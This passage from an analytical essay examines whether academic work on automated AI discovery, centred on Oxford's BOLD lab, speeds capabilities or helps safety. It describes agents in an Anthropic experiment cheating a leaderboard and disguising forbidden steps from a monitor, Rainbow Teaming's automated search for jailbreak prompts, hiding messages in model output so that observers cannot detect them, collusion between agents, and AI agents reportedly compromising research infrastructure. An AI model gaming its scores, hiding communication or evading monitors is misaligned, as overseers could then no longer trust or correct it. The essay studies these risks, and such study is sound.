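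BOLD is likely to strengthen these links. Companies are funding some of its doctoral students, Nvidia has given BOLD's teams computing power and engineering support, and ITPro reports that the lab will encourage commercial spin-outs. Because of these ties, the companies' engineers may hear about a promising result before it is published and may be better prepared to use it, though the ties don't give the companies exclusive rights to the research.

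### The difference in resources

BOLD's public grant, if it receives all of it, is about £5 million (roughly $7 million) a year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 100,000 times BOLD's annual grant.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in research resources. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that mostly serve customers, while BOLD's grant leaves out donated computing power and university salaries. Some widely used ideas on Barnett's list also needed only a few chips. The gap matters most in the later stages, when someone has to test an idea on a large model and a university depends on companies to finish the work.

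Companies also have their own discovery systems. Google DeepMind described one in its 2025 announcement *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the system runs each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further edits. The Oxford researchers use the same outer loop, but Google has stronger models and direct access to its own code.

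According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training, although a single gain of 1% brings later systems forward by only about three days.

DeepMind has also worked on learned rules for reinforcement learning, the Oxford lab's subject. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues trained a neural network that determines what agents predict and how they update. An outer loop adjusted this network to raise the scores of many agents playing 57 Atari games. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also did well on games not used to discover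 it. DeepMind's system learned most of the rule, whereas Discovered Policy Optimisation had changed only the penalty inside an existing algorithm.

### Would companies have found the same things?

Academic work speeds up capabilities very little if companies would soon have made the same discoveries. This argument is strong for some of the Oxford results. DeepMind researchers (Oh et al.) were already discovering reinforcement-learning rules in 2020, two years before Discovered Policy Optimisation, and *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* places both in the same line of work. Google researchers published Lion in 2023, so automated algorithm search was an established idea in industry before DiscoPOP.

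The case is less clear for DiscoGen, which could have saved a frontier developer some months of work or none. OpenAI had already built MLE-Bench, a suite of 75 machine-learning tasks, and a frontier developer has the staff to write a task generator around its own code. But companies had not published anything of DiscoGen's size, and they may have had private versions or other priorities.

The argument fails if it treats every academic result as replaceable. Other researchers might well have corrected the flaw that AdamW fixed, but nobody knows when, and even a short delay can matter. Suppose academics publish an optimiser worth a 10% gain one year before a company would have found it. Models trained during that year arrive about a month earlier. Later models arrive at almost the same time as they would have otherwise, because the company would have had the optimiser by then anyway. The discovery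 therefore brings a dangerous capability closer only if that capability arrives within the year, or if the gain has sped up other research.

BOLD's supporters argue instead that academics should explore what companies neglect. Jim Naismith, who heads Oxford's science division, said the lab would look for "high risk, high reward breakthroughs outside the current LLM approach". Companies have good reasons to neglect such work. They have built their software and bought their chips for large models trained with backpropagation, so an alternative would have to be much better to justify the cost of switching.

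Academic research on methods that no company is pursuing is less likely to succeed but has a larger effect if it does. For example, a hypothetical conventional optimiser project might have a one-in-ten chance of producing a 10% gain that frontier developers adopt. On average, it would bring later systems forward by about three days, until somebody else found the same thing. A search for an alternative to backpropagation might have a one-in-a-hundred chance of doubling training efficiency. Its average effect would be a little over two days, but success would bring later systems forward by seven and a half months, and that advance might last for years because no company was looking for the same thing.

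Scale is the main obstacle for unconventional methods too. A new training method might work only on small models, or its benefits might appear only on large ones, so a company would want evidence before redesigning its systems. BOLD plans to start with broad exploratory experiments, then validate the most promising ideas. More computing power for that second phase would let it produce more of the evidence itself, so a frontier developer could adopt the result sooner.

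## What the same methods offer safety research

A discovery system improves whatever its score measures. In most of the examples so far, the score was accuracy, reward in a game or training speed, but the outer loop works just as well with other scores. If the score is how often a trained model resists harmful requests, the same system searches for training methods that make models safer. As long as a usable safety score exists, whoever chooses the score decides whether the search serves capabilities or safety.

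### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The fullest test of this idea came from a company, Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that invent training methods to correct specific faults in language models. The three did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme, though Jiaxin Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. They call the agents automated alignment researchers. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

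For each fault, four agents first survey the published methods. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each reads the survey and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it. It then uses the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result on a shared leaderboard. The agent then starts again with a file of notes on what it has tried.

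The score combines three to five public safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

Here, a method's result on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the baseline (the original model's score) and a perfect score of 1. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they can't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

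Other rules guard against false gains:

- The agents never see the benchmarks' test questions, and they don't know that a further, held-out benchmark exists.
- A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reads the code before training. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
- The scoring program disqualifies a method if the trained model becomes significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
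- The agents can't revise their short papers after seeing the results.

The agents made progress on all ten faults, though by very different amounts:

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
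| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
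| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every fault, the leading method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark, which plays the same role as a meta-test. Chen and colleagues then applied the leading methods that did best on that benchmark to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement remained. They also tested the retrained models with Petri, a program that converses with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the retrained models did better in almost every comparison. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

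A monitor later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent ran an unchanged method again to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden step. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same safeguards might fail against an agent that was.

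### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Anthropic's team implemented them and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

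The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the agents closed 26% and the best human idea closed 12%. On three of the faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities.

The contest was uneven because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each fault and learned from every score. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at frontier developers might have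 had better ideas.

Cost is a reason to use this arrangement. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. One person working for eight hours costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid.

The agents did not need people to give them a research direction either. They got similar results in the 30 runs where they started from one of the human ideas and the 30 where they chose their own. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended research questions. The difference suggests that a clear score can make up for much of the judgement these agents lack.

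A smaller experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is encouraging for using each generation of AI to align the next. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covers only the ten faults, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ in other ways.

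### What the experiment owes to academic work

Anthropic supplied the agents and the system they worked in. The design resembles the Oxford lab's outer loop, but Chen and colleagues built their own version, so any influence from the lab was probably indirect.

It is much clearer that the agents relied on published research in general. For each fault, they mostly converged on one family of known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, usually Direct Preference Optimization, which Stanford researchers had introduced in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. The team tested each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies and non-profits wrote part of this literature, but the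 agents would have had less to work with if universities had published nothing.

University safety groups could also build on the work of Chen and colleagues, who released their code and benchmarks. The experiments use little compute by the standards of the field. At half an hour each, 1,600 training runs take about 800 hours on one H200, compared with 35,000 for the whole DiscoGen project. A group would still have to pay for access to a strong model. Anthropic did not need a university to run the loop, so academic groups may contribute more by adding methods and benchmarks for automated research systems to use.

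### DiscoPOP and unlearning

DiscoPOP was an attempt to improve Direct Preference Optimization, the method that Anthropic's agents often chose. Only two of its seven authors, Lu and Foerster, were from the Oxford lab. Four were at the University of Cambridge and one was at Sakana AI.

Lu and colleagues tested how well models trained with DiscoPOP wrote, but not whether those models refused harmful requests more often, so DiscoPOP's effect on safety is unknown.

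A loss function of this kind trains a model to give whatever kind of answer people preferred, whether careful or flattering. Lu and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to train a model to produce harmful output.

The same search could still be useful for safety if its score measured safety. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data that an agent could use, and concluded that the objective mattered more. DiscoPOP's search was for better objectives. A safety group could replace the conversation score with a set of safety benchmarks and leave the rest of the system largely unchanged.

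DiscoGen comes closer to this, because one of its 14 fields is unlearning. Alistair Letcher, an Oxford researcher on the project, built this part. Unlearning could be useful if, for example, a developer discovered that a model had learned dangerous information and wanted to remove it without training a new model.

Unlearning accounts for 85,176 of DiscoGen's 99 billion tasks, or fewer than one in a million, so an agent that practised on tasks drawn at random would almost never get an unlearning task. Goldie and colleagues recommend drawing equally often from each field, which would make unlearning one task in 14. A safety group could also train an agent on unlearning alone, or add new safety fields, which Goldie and colleagues say takes only small changes to existing code. There is no evidence so far that DiscoGen has produced an unlearning method that developers rely on.

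### Searching for harmful prompts

The Oxford researchers have a more direct safety result in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues used open-ended search to find prompts that make language models give harmful answers. The result belongs at least as much to Meta as to the Oxford lab, because nine of the twelve authors listed Meta as an affiliation and two listed Oxford. Those two were Foerster and Andrei Lupu, who was one of the three lead authors. Four authors, including Rocktäschel, listed UCL.

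The search fills a 10-by-10 grid of prompts, sorted by kind of harm along one side and style of attack along the other. At each step, the program takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it to suit another. The model under attack answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the one produced by the second cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer in that cell. The technique comes from MAP-Elites, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune published in 2015 for finding many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

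Variety matters because a model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another. Moving prompts between cells also speeds up the search, since an attack that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search without using its earlier finds, or kept each prompt in its own cell, they found fewer successful attacks.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe. The researchers then used the search to generate 1,500 harmful prompts against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them, and tested it on the other 300. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, while the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

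The 300 test prompts were an easy test because they came from the same search as the training prompts. When the researchers reran the whole search on the retrained model, they still found working attacks for 39% of the grid. That figure is more realistic because real attackers also adapt, but it is still a large improvement on 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of attack and training to lower it, though they did not try this.

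Anyone can use the search to attack a model or defend one. On average, the prompts were about half as successful against other models as against the one they were developed for, so an attacker could develop them on an open model and then try them on a closed one. Defenders benefit most if they run the search before releasing a model and train on what it finds. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current models would resist.

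### Coordination and collusion

Two other lines of Foerster's work relate to safety, but people did that research without a discovery system. This work counts in the lab's favour, but it doesn't show that automated discovery helps safety.

The first is zero-shot coordination, or working with unfamiliar partners. In 2020 Foerster and three colleagues at Facebook AI Research, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, illustrated the problem with a game in their paper on a training method called Other-Play. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and win every time. Agents that settled on one of the nine separately would match only once in nine games on average. The tenth lever is worth slightly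 less, but it is the only one that stands out, so strangers can agree on it. Other-Play trains agents to avoid conventions that a new partner couldn't guess. An AI system that relied on such conventions could misunderstand the people it worked with.

AI systems might also secretly work together against the people in charge of them. In 2022 Christian Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere showed how to hide a message in an AI model's output without changing the output's statistical pattern, so that even an observer who knew the model would have no statistical way to detect the message. This means people can't rely only on reading what AI agents send to each other, though the method could also help someone who wanted to hide messages. Foerster also co-wrote, with dozens of others, a 2024 survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language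 Models*, which treats collusion between agents as an open problem.

### Safety for systems that keep changing

Researchers have also studied the dangers of open-ended systems. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, which Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wrote at Uber's AI lab, describes how the experimenter's goals, the search's rewards and the resulting agents' goals can differ. In ordinary training, the reward usually reflects the experimenter's goal directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful.

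Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's main example is evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence, along with people who use birth control and devote their lives to art. They regard this as fortunate, since much of what people value comes from pursuing goals other than survival and reproduction. But it also means that an open-ended search could produce capable agents with goals that nobody chose.

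The paper makes few firm recommendations but proposes some experiments. In one, researchers would stop a search partway, make several copies and let each continue with different random numbers. If the copies ended up with similar results, the search would be more predictable than it looks. Another would use a MAP-Elites grid to test whether a search can fill the desirable cells without finding a good solution for the forbidden ones. Rainbow Teaming later did the opposite with the same kind of grid, filling every cell with something harmful so that developers could train against it.

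Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that most existing safety methods assume predefined goals and that current alignment techniques assume a model and an environment that stay the same. The researchers, from the German security institute CISPA and from Microsoft, base part of their argument on a formal definition of open-endedness. Let Mₜ stand for what an observer can predict after watching a system until time t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

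- Novelty: however far ahead one looks, a still later output exists that Mₜ predicts even less well.
- Learnability: an observer who keeps watching until a later time predicts future outputs better than Mₜ does.

A safety test resembles Mₜ because it reflects what people knew when they wrote it. If the system is open-ended, the first condition means it will eventually produce things those people could not have foreseen. The second condition offers some hope, since people who keep studying the system can update their tests, but they have to do so as fast as the system changes.

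Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest overseers that adapt along with the system, limits on how far each new result may depart from earlier ones, and a cap on complexity so that people can still understand the results. They also argue that nobody can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. Their position paper has no experiments testing how well these measures would work. It addresses the whole field, citing The AI Scientist as one example and Rainbow Teaming as a useful application, and does not single out the Oxford lab.

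Most of today's discovery agents are not open-ended in this sense. DiscoGen's agents work on a fixed task with a fixed goal, and the variety of ideas from Anthropic's agents stayed flat or fell slightly during a run. The warnings apply better to agents that rebuild their own scaffolds and run almost indefinitely, which Goldie and colleagues propose as future research. Such agents would need safety methods that nobody has tested yet. Research on open-ended systems can therefore create more safety work as well as help people do it.

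### Whether researchers can score safety

Capability research has an advantage because its results are easier to score, and even an existing safety score may measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. On many benchmarks, more capable models scored better, so a developer could present progress in capabilities as progress in safety. A discovery system optimizing for such a benchmark might mostly find ways to make models more capable.

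The newer experiments partly answer this criticism, because their safety gains were not just gains in general ability. Anthropic's agents had half an hour to retrain a small model and could not copy a stronger one, which left little room for a large gain in general ability. The experiment's check on general abilities rejected only methods that made the model worse, so it can't rule out some gain. In Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment, the model became much more resistant to attack while its general scores fell slightly.

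A search can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would make models help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge counted every prompt in the final grids as a success. Human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model. In their main experiments, the researchers had the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, partly because a search can exploit a numerical score or reach its maximum and stop improving.

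A harder problem is that some faults have no benchmark, because they are rare or have not appeared yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would then have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a full test. Universities could help at modest cost, since every existing discovery agent could work on a new benchmark as soon as somebody published it.

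Slow feedback is another disadvantage. Five agents can make more than 150 attempts in two days if each attempt needs half an hour of training. If a fault appeared only after an AI system had worked on something for two days, the same agents could test five ideas in that time. Long tasks slow down capability research too, but Chen and colleagues expect feedback to remain easier to get there, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

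Automation is least reliable where people cannot recognise a correct answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such problems because its mistakes may go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues cite this paper, and they chose faults with public benchmarks partly because of this risk. One problem they left out is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. A self-improving AI would soon produce such work. Automated research could therefore bring forward fixes for jailbreaks and deception in small models by many months and still do little for the safety margin, if the last method to arrive is one nobody knows how to score.

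## The researchers' own case, and the replies

Researchers who build discovery systems know about many of these dangers, and some have publicly explained why they continue. Foerster answered a question about safety in a January 2025 interview, and he has co-written position papers on open release and on AI that works alongside people. Jeff Clune, who supervised The AI Scientist with him, explained his choice in a 2026 essay. They argue that the algorithms are narrow, that openness makes AI safer, that people can stay involved in the research, and that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway. Neither wrote a formal defence of academic work on automated discovery, so any list of their premises is partly a reconstruction.

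### Narrow algorithms

Cashin-Garbutt asked Foerster how he ensured that his lab's learning methods were safe. He replied that the algorithms could solve only the tasks that researchers trained them on. He contrasted them with "extremely powerful, open-ended generative AI systems", which have safety problems of their own. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. The lab's algorithms can do only what researchers train them to do.
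2. The most serious dangers come from powerful general systems that can do far more.
3. The lab's algorithms therefore don't bring those dangers.

Foerster did not claim that narrow algorithms are harmless. He added straight away that somebody could use them for "nefarious purposes".

The first premise is true of the agents that the lab trains, but not of learning algorithms, which are used to train other systems. A neural network that has learned to make the simulated Ant robot walk can't do much else. Discovered Policy Optimisation, a learning algorithm, came from a search on Ant alone, and researchers then used it to train robots with quite different bodies. Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that the lab wanted algorithms that generalise well enough for people to use them "off the shelf" on real problems. He also expected reinforcement learning to help with language models' weakness at making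 decisions and taking actions. An algorithm that did this would make a general system more capable, even if researchers had found it using narrow tasks.

Foerster was talking mainly about reinforcement learning, and his answer fits that work better than it fits the lab's work with language models. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, had already written DiscoPOP by then, and The AI Scientist also used general-purpose models for a narrow job.

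DiscoGen moved the lab further from narrow work, because it is meant to produce agents that are good at discovery in general. Goldie and colleagues compare it to the computer-generated game worlds that researchers have used to train agents to handle unfamiliar levels. They held four fields out of their own tuning experiment but advise anyone training an agent in practice to use every field, for "breadth of experience".

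The experiment gives some evidence that this breadth is achievable. In the held-out fields, instructions tuned on one task produced a valid algorithm in 65% of attempts, and instructions tuned on 30 tasks did so in 72%. The gain is small and uncertain, but the researchers hope to increase this kind of gain.

Goldie and colleagues' defence of their agents as confined specialists is more careful than Foerster's interview answer. They also run the agents in a container that separates them from the rest of the computer. These limits reduce the risk that an agent will cause harm directly, but do much less to reduce the risk of faster AI progress, because the agents specialise in machine learning. An agent that was superhuman only at designing learning algorithms could still speed up AI research.

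Foerster described this work in similar terms in December 2025. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts research on self-improving AI into categories. It places The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve under systems that change their own algorithms or architecture, and lists safety among the open problems there. Full recursive self-improvement has a separate category, which the paper calls theoretical. The lab can therefore reasonably answer the charge that it is building a dangerous general agent by pointing out that its systems are narrow, but this is a poor answer to the charge that it is helping others build one sooner.

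### Open release

Foerster's answer to the misuse problem was to open-source everything the lab made. People working on cybersecurity could then study the same algorithms as an attacker and prepare for them. He described this openness, and the collective intelligence of many scientists, as "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term". The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody could put a powerful algorithm to harmful use.
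2. Defenders can prepare for an algorithm much better if they can study it.
3. Many scientists working in the open will find more problems and solutions than a few companies working in secret.
4. Researchers should therefore release what they make.

Foerster had already helped to develop this case in a long position paper, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the benefits of openly released AI outweigh its risks. Foerster is the last of its 25 authors, and according to a note, not all of them share every view in it. The shorter conference version, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), leaves out the argument about much more capable future systems.

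In the conference version, the researchers examined what developers had released for each of 40 language models. Developers had published the weights of about half the models. They had mostly kept training data private, along with the code and data for safety tests, so outsiders often couldn't repeat the tests behind the developers' safety claims.

Eiras and colleagues give several examples of openness helping safety. Researchers have searched public training data for toxic text and studied the internal workings of open models. They have also shown that a little extra training can make a model safer or remove its safeguards. Closed models are not reliably safe either. People have bypassed their safeguards, and an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. Eiras and colleagues also argue that a lack of information is seldom what stops people from building weapons,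 because they would still need materials, equipment and money.

The long version makes a more speculative case for openly developing AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Open development would let many more scientists work on alignment. It would also reveal failures early, which might delay the creation of a dangerous system, and people could use open systems to watch for misuse of closed ones.

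Eiras and colleagues add an argument about power that applies even if alignment succeeds. They define technical alignment as making an AI system do what its creators and providers intend, and what they intend might be bad for everyone else. A company or government with the only such system would have power that nobody could check. If regulators and consumers had similar systems, they could defend their own interests. Foerster expressed the same worry in the interview, saying he disliked the "accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies".

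These are serious reasons to prefer open AI to closed AI of the same ability, but they have much less bearing on whether open research makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Eiras and colleagues suggest that if AI becomes uncontrollable before anyone has solved alignment, it will hardly matter whether the AI was open or closed, since nobody could contain it. But the timing would still matter, and open research could make this happen sooner by helping every developer at once. Their only argument about timing is that early warnings might slow developers down, but warnings do that only if developers act on them.

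Release is also permanent. Eiras and colleagues count this as a disadvantage, because a developer can restrict access to a faulty closed model but can't recall an open one. They reply that attackers will lose interest in old models as better closed ones appear with stronger monitoring. This reply works less well for algorithms, because people can use an old training method, such as AdamW, on the newest model.

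Companies can also use open research without publishing their own. Weston and Foerster themselves note that some industrial labs are moving away from open research. A licence that requires users to share their changes would help only a little, because it covers the code but not the idea behind it. A frontier developer could write its own version of a published loss function in an afternoon. As companies publish less, the exchange becomes more one-sided, and open release may strengthen the closed companies that Foerster wants to weaken.

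For openness to help, defenders must also be able to use what they learn in time. Suppose a frontier developer needs two months to adopt a new training method, while safety researchers need six months to identify the new risks it creates and work out how to test for them. If both groups receive the method on the same day, models trained with it will be in use for four months before the tests are ready. A four-month head start for the safety researchers would close the gap. Computer-security researchers often give a similar head start by telling a software company about a flaw before they publish it. But an algorithm has no single owner who can fix it, so a head start is useful only when safety researchers have something specific to prepare.

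Some of the optimism about defence also looks less justified now. Eiras and colleagues judged in 2024 that advanced open models added little to the risk of cyberattacks, partly because there was no evidence that AI could find new flaws in software. By September 2026, the newsletter Turing Post was reporting that OpenAI had paused some of its training after AI agents compromised research infrastructure at Hugging Face. The agents belonged to a closed developer, so the incident also shows that keeping a model private does not make it safe.

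By the end of 2025, Foerster was defending a more qualified position than releasing everything. He and Weston still argue that science advances fastest when researchers publish their results, and they warn companies not to use the danger of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. But they also say that researchers should consider "managed openness" where it would prevent harm to society, and keep reviewing the question as AI becomes more capable. Since two people wrote the paper, it may reflect a compromise more than a change of mind.

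Weston and Foerster do not say who should manage openness, what researchers should hold back or for how long. In discovery research, managed openness could mean publishing an algorithm immediately but giving safety groups early access to tools for training stronger discovery agents. BOLD will have to consider such choices because it has promised open release and, according to the University of Oxford, wants to combine academic openness with the pace of leading industrial labs.

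Defenders of openness have a good answer to part of this criticism. Almost all the evidence about self-improvement inside frontier developers comes from the developers themselves. To check it, outsiders need tasks, agent software and scoring programs they can inspect and run. DiscoGen and the NanoGPT speedrun provide some of these. Without such tools, governments and the public would have to trust companies' accounts of how close they are to automating AI research.

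Access to the models also matters. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, criticised Anthropic in June 2026 for using its best model in its own frontier research while restricting others from doing the same. In a thread quoted by Willison, he argued that a company that has the best model and wants AI to slow down should bar its own staff from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. In his view, the frontier would then stop moving and power would be less concentrated. That is doubtful, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Howard himself does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather "open it up and democratize it".

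To check companies' claims, however, researchers need open tests, but they don't need to publish every new training method. A university could release a benchmark and its results while withholding an algorithm that would make frontier models much cheaper to train. This distinction is hard to apply to DiscoGen, because a company can use the same tasks to test an agent or to train it. The need for outside checking is therefore a stronger argument for publishing evaluation tools than for publishing algorithms, and the case for publishing task generators is mixed.

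### People in the loop

Weston and Foerster's main proposal concerns how people and AI should do research together. They oppose the pursuit of AI that improves itself without human help, and recommend co-improvement, which means building AI to do AI research together with people and not in their place. Their case is roughly:

1. AI can't yet improve itself reliably, and letting it try alone risks misuse and misalignment.
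2. People and AI are good at different things, so they can make faster progress together.
3. People who take part at every step can notice problems and steer the research.
4. Co-improvement is therefore both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

To pursue co-improvement, researchers would write benchmarks for how well an AI system collaborates, then create training data and methods to raise its scores. The skills would cover all of research, from choosing a problem and designing an experiment to analysing errors and writing up the result. Weston and Foerster include developing safety methods among these activities. They say co-improvement aims at better research, whereas full automation, as in systems like The AI Scientist, speeds up the production of papers and other output.

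The researchers expect faster progress because past breakthroughs took people a great deal of trial and error. One of their examples is the combination of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, with AlexNet, the neural network that showed what such a dataset made possible. A capable AI research partner could shorten the search for the next breakthrough.

Weston and Foerster's safety argument rests partly on the idea that some models are unsafe because they are not capable enough. A jailbreak, for instance, can work because the model doesn't realize it is being tricked, and people and AI could work together on such weaknesses. They also hope that AI with superhuman skill in machine-learning theory might help people build provably safe systems. They accept that greater capabilities can cause greater harm. Their position paper has no experiment comparing co-improvement with autonomous research,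 so both halves of its conclusion are predictions.

The claim that people and AI complement each other is plausible for current systems. An expert quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) said that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve. The magazine also reported that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

But by proposing to make AI research faster, Weston and Foerster concede that new capabilities will arrive sooner. In terms of the safety margin, co-improvement would increase both c, the advance in capabilities, and s, the advance in safety methods. They give reasons to expect s to rise, but none to expect it to rise by more than c. They also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as autonomous self-improvement would. They recommend co-improvement partly because it would get there faster.

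It is also unclear what would keep people involved once they became the slowest part of the process. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 for human judgement and 80 for work that AI can speed up. If AI does its share 10 times faster, the project takes 28 hours. Replacing the person with AI that judges equally well, at the same tenfold speed, would cut this to 10 hours, making the project 2.8 times as fast. If AI works 100 times faster instead of 10, the project takes 20.8 hours with the person and one hour without, so removing the person makes it almost 21 times as fast.

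In general, if people's work takes a share h of the original time and AI works g times as fast as a person, then

speed-up from removing people = 1 − h + hg

The temptation to remove people therefore grows as the AI gets faster. The calculation assumes that the AI's judgement is as good as people's, which is not yet true. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to outdo people in more and more areas. If they are right, the advantage that makes co-improvement faster today would shrink.

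The training they propose might hasten this. An AI system that had learned to help with every stage of research would have many of the skills needed to do the research alone. A developer could later drop the human partner without building a new system. OpenAI already presents human direction as a stage in automation. Its automated research intern works under human direction, but Turing Post reports that the company is also still working out how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

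Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of scientific and economic decisions. Stating that value will not keep people involved if competitors can move faster without them. Protecting the human role would require something more, such as a law, a condition of funding or a technical barrier that stops an AI system from changing its own training without approval. The Institute for Security and Technology aims to develop risk thresholds and ways of monitoring systems that can modify themselves through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It says there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on its form.

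Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind offers a more hopeful comparison, between AI and children. In a talk described in Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he pointed out that societies already raise intelligent beings safely by surrounding them with education, institutions and norms. Open-ended AI that took part in human culture might likewise be safer than a tool isolated in a laboratory. Air Street Press adds that this would require visibility, control and the right incentives, none of which are guaranteed. The comparison is also limited because a child takes almost two decades to grow up, which gives parents and teachers time to notice and correct mistakes, and because a child, unlike software, can't be copied.

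The co-improvement paper lists Meta's research division as the only affiliation for Foerster and his co-author, so it is good evidence of Foerster's own opinions but does not set policy for the Oxford lab or BOLD. Meta would also benefit from AI that made its researchers more productive. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence that co-improvement would help safety as much as speed. BOLD's planned work on co-scientists could provide some of that evidence.

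### Inevitability

Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers of self-improving AI and has thought about them for more than a decade. He has co-written papers on the risks and has advised governments about them. He isn't a member of the Oxford lab, and he wrote the essay after co-founding Recursive Superintelligence. His argument still matters here because other academics could use it to defend their work. He gives three reasons, from which he draws a conclusion:

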